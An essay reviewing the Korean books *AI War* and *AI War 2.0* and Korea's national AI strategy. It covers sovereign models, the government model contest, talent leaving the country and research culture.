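The first *AI War* is a dialogue in which Han asks the questions and Ha answers them, so the book's arguments for Korean models are probably Ha's. On Librairie Coréenne, the publisher describes Han as a first-generation Korean AI researcher who majored in AI in the 1980s and lived through the "AI winter," when funding and interest collapsed.

Ha expects the world to divide into those with very large AI models and those without. He fears that people will reach other services through ChatGPT and similar systems, which would become a "black hole for all personal data," and concludes that Korea must build its own competitive system. He ranks Korea between sixth and tenth in the world in AI overall, but in the top two or three in very large models, because only four countries had any and only three had built an industry around them. Being one of four is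 little evidence of the models' quality. Ha also worked for Naver, which was about to sell such a model.

The worry about personal data is a stronger reason to run AI in Korea than to train it there. A Korean company can download a foreign model whose weights are public and run it on its own servers without sending data abroad. A better argument for Korean models is that foreign developers might stop publishing their weights, or their governments might stop them.

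The government has chosen to pay for Korean models through a contest. According to an early 2026 column on Korea's AI strategy in Herald Business, the eventual winners will receive more than 200 billion won (roughly $140 million) in public money for data, rented chips and staff. Naver Cloud and NC AI had already been eliminated by then. The science ministry had ruled that Naver Cloud's entry was not independent enough because it used a component from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The rule makes sense if the aim is to be able to build every part without foreign help, but less sense if the aim is to keep data at home, since a borrowed component on a Korean server sends no data to China.

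A speaker in *AI War 2.0* also argues that the big cloud companies are better placed to profit from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic, because they already have services through which agents can act, while OpenAI and Anthropic lack a platform of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless stayed among the leaders in building models. The argument may be more useful in Korea, where Naver and Kakao already have the customers and could offer them agents built on another company's model.

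### Computing, talent and the problems to work on

Much of the joint program resembles what the government later did. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회·과학기술정보통신부, 2026), the national action plan of February 2026, covers twelve strategic fields, including computing infrastructure, talent, models and defense. The government did not create the new ministry that Han and Ha proposed, but in October 2025 it raised the science minister to deputy prime minister. The resemblance is poor evidence of Han's influence. Money Today's *Ha Jung-woo* (2026) reports that Ha was in the president's office while officials were drafting the plan and that he now helps lead the committee responsible for it.

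The speaker in *AI War 2.0* says that almost all of the best new PhDs from Korea's AI graduate schools go abroad, mostly to the United States, where they find better colleagues, better pay and as many chips as they need. A national data center would help with access to chips, but it would do less to give them better colleagues in Korea, because strong researchers are in the United States partly to work with each other.

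The speaker also notes that Korea ranks third in the world in number of computer vision papers, but that relatively few Korean papers affect industry or attract attention abroad. He attributes this partly to Korean institutions lacking the brand of a Google or an OpenAI and doing too little to promote their results. Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor who helped invent the attention mechanism that modern language models rely on, has a different explanation. In *조경현 뉴욕대 "韓 AI, 추격보다 큰 문제 도전할 용기부터"*, 김미정 (2026) reports that Cho argues Korea needs a research culture that takes on big problems before it tries to catch up in particular technologies. Cho wants the government and companies to give researchers confidence that they can work at the frontier even with limited resources, which he thinks would also keep more of them in Korea.

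If the speaker is right, Korea should publicize its papers better and release more code, but in Cho's view publicity would only bring more attention to work that few people need. The Chinese company DeepSeek is some evidence for Cho. Few people outside the field had heard of it before January 2025, when it released a strong reasoning model at a low price and the industry took notice. Cho's best-known work came from a university group with modest computing power, but that was in 2014, and many frontier experiments now cost far more than a university can pay.

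It is harder to tell how Han weighs safety against catching up. According to the publisher, Ha thinks a country that secures AGI on its own would be more powerful than a nuclear-armed state. That view gives Korea a strong reason to hurry, but also a reason to want inspections like those most countries accept for nuclear material. The publisher's summary of the joint program includes no safety measures among its proposals, but *AI War 2.0* has sections on safety inspections and on who should manage the risks of open-source AI. The omission may only reflect what the publisher thought would sell a book about national rivalry.
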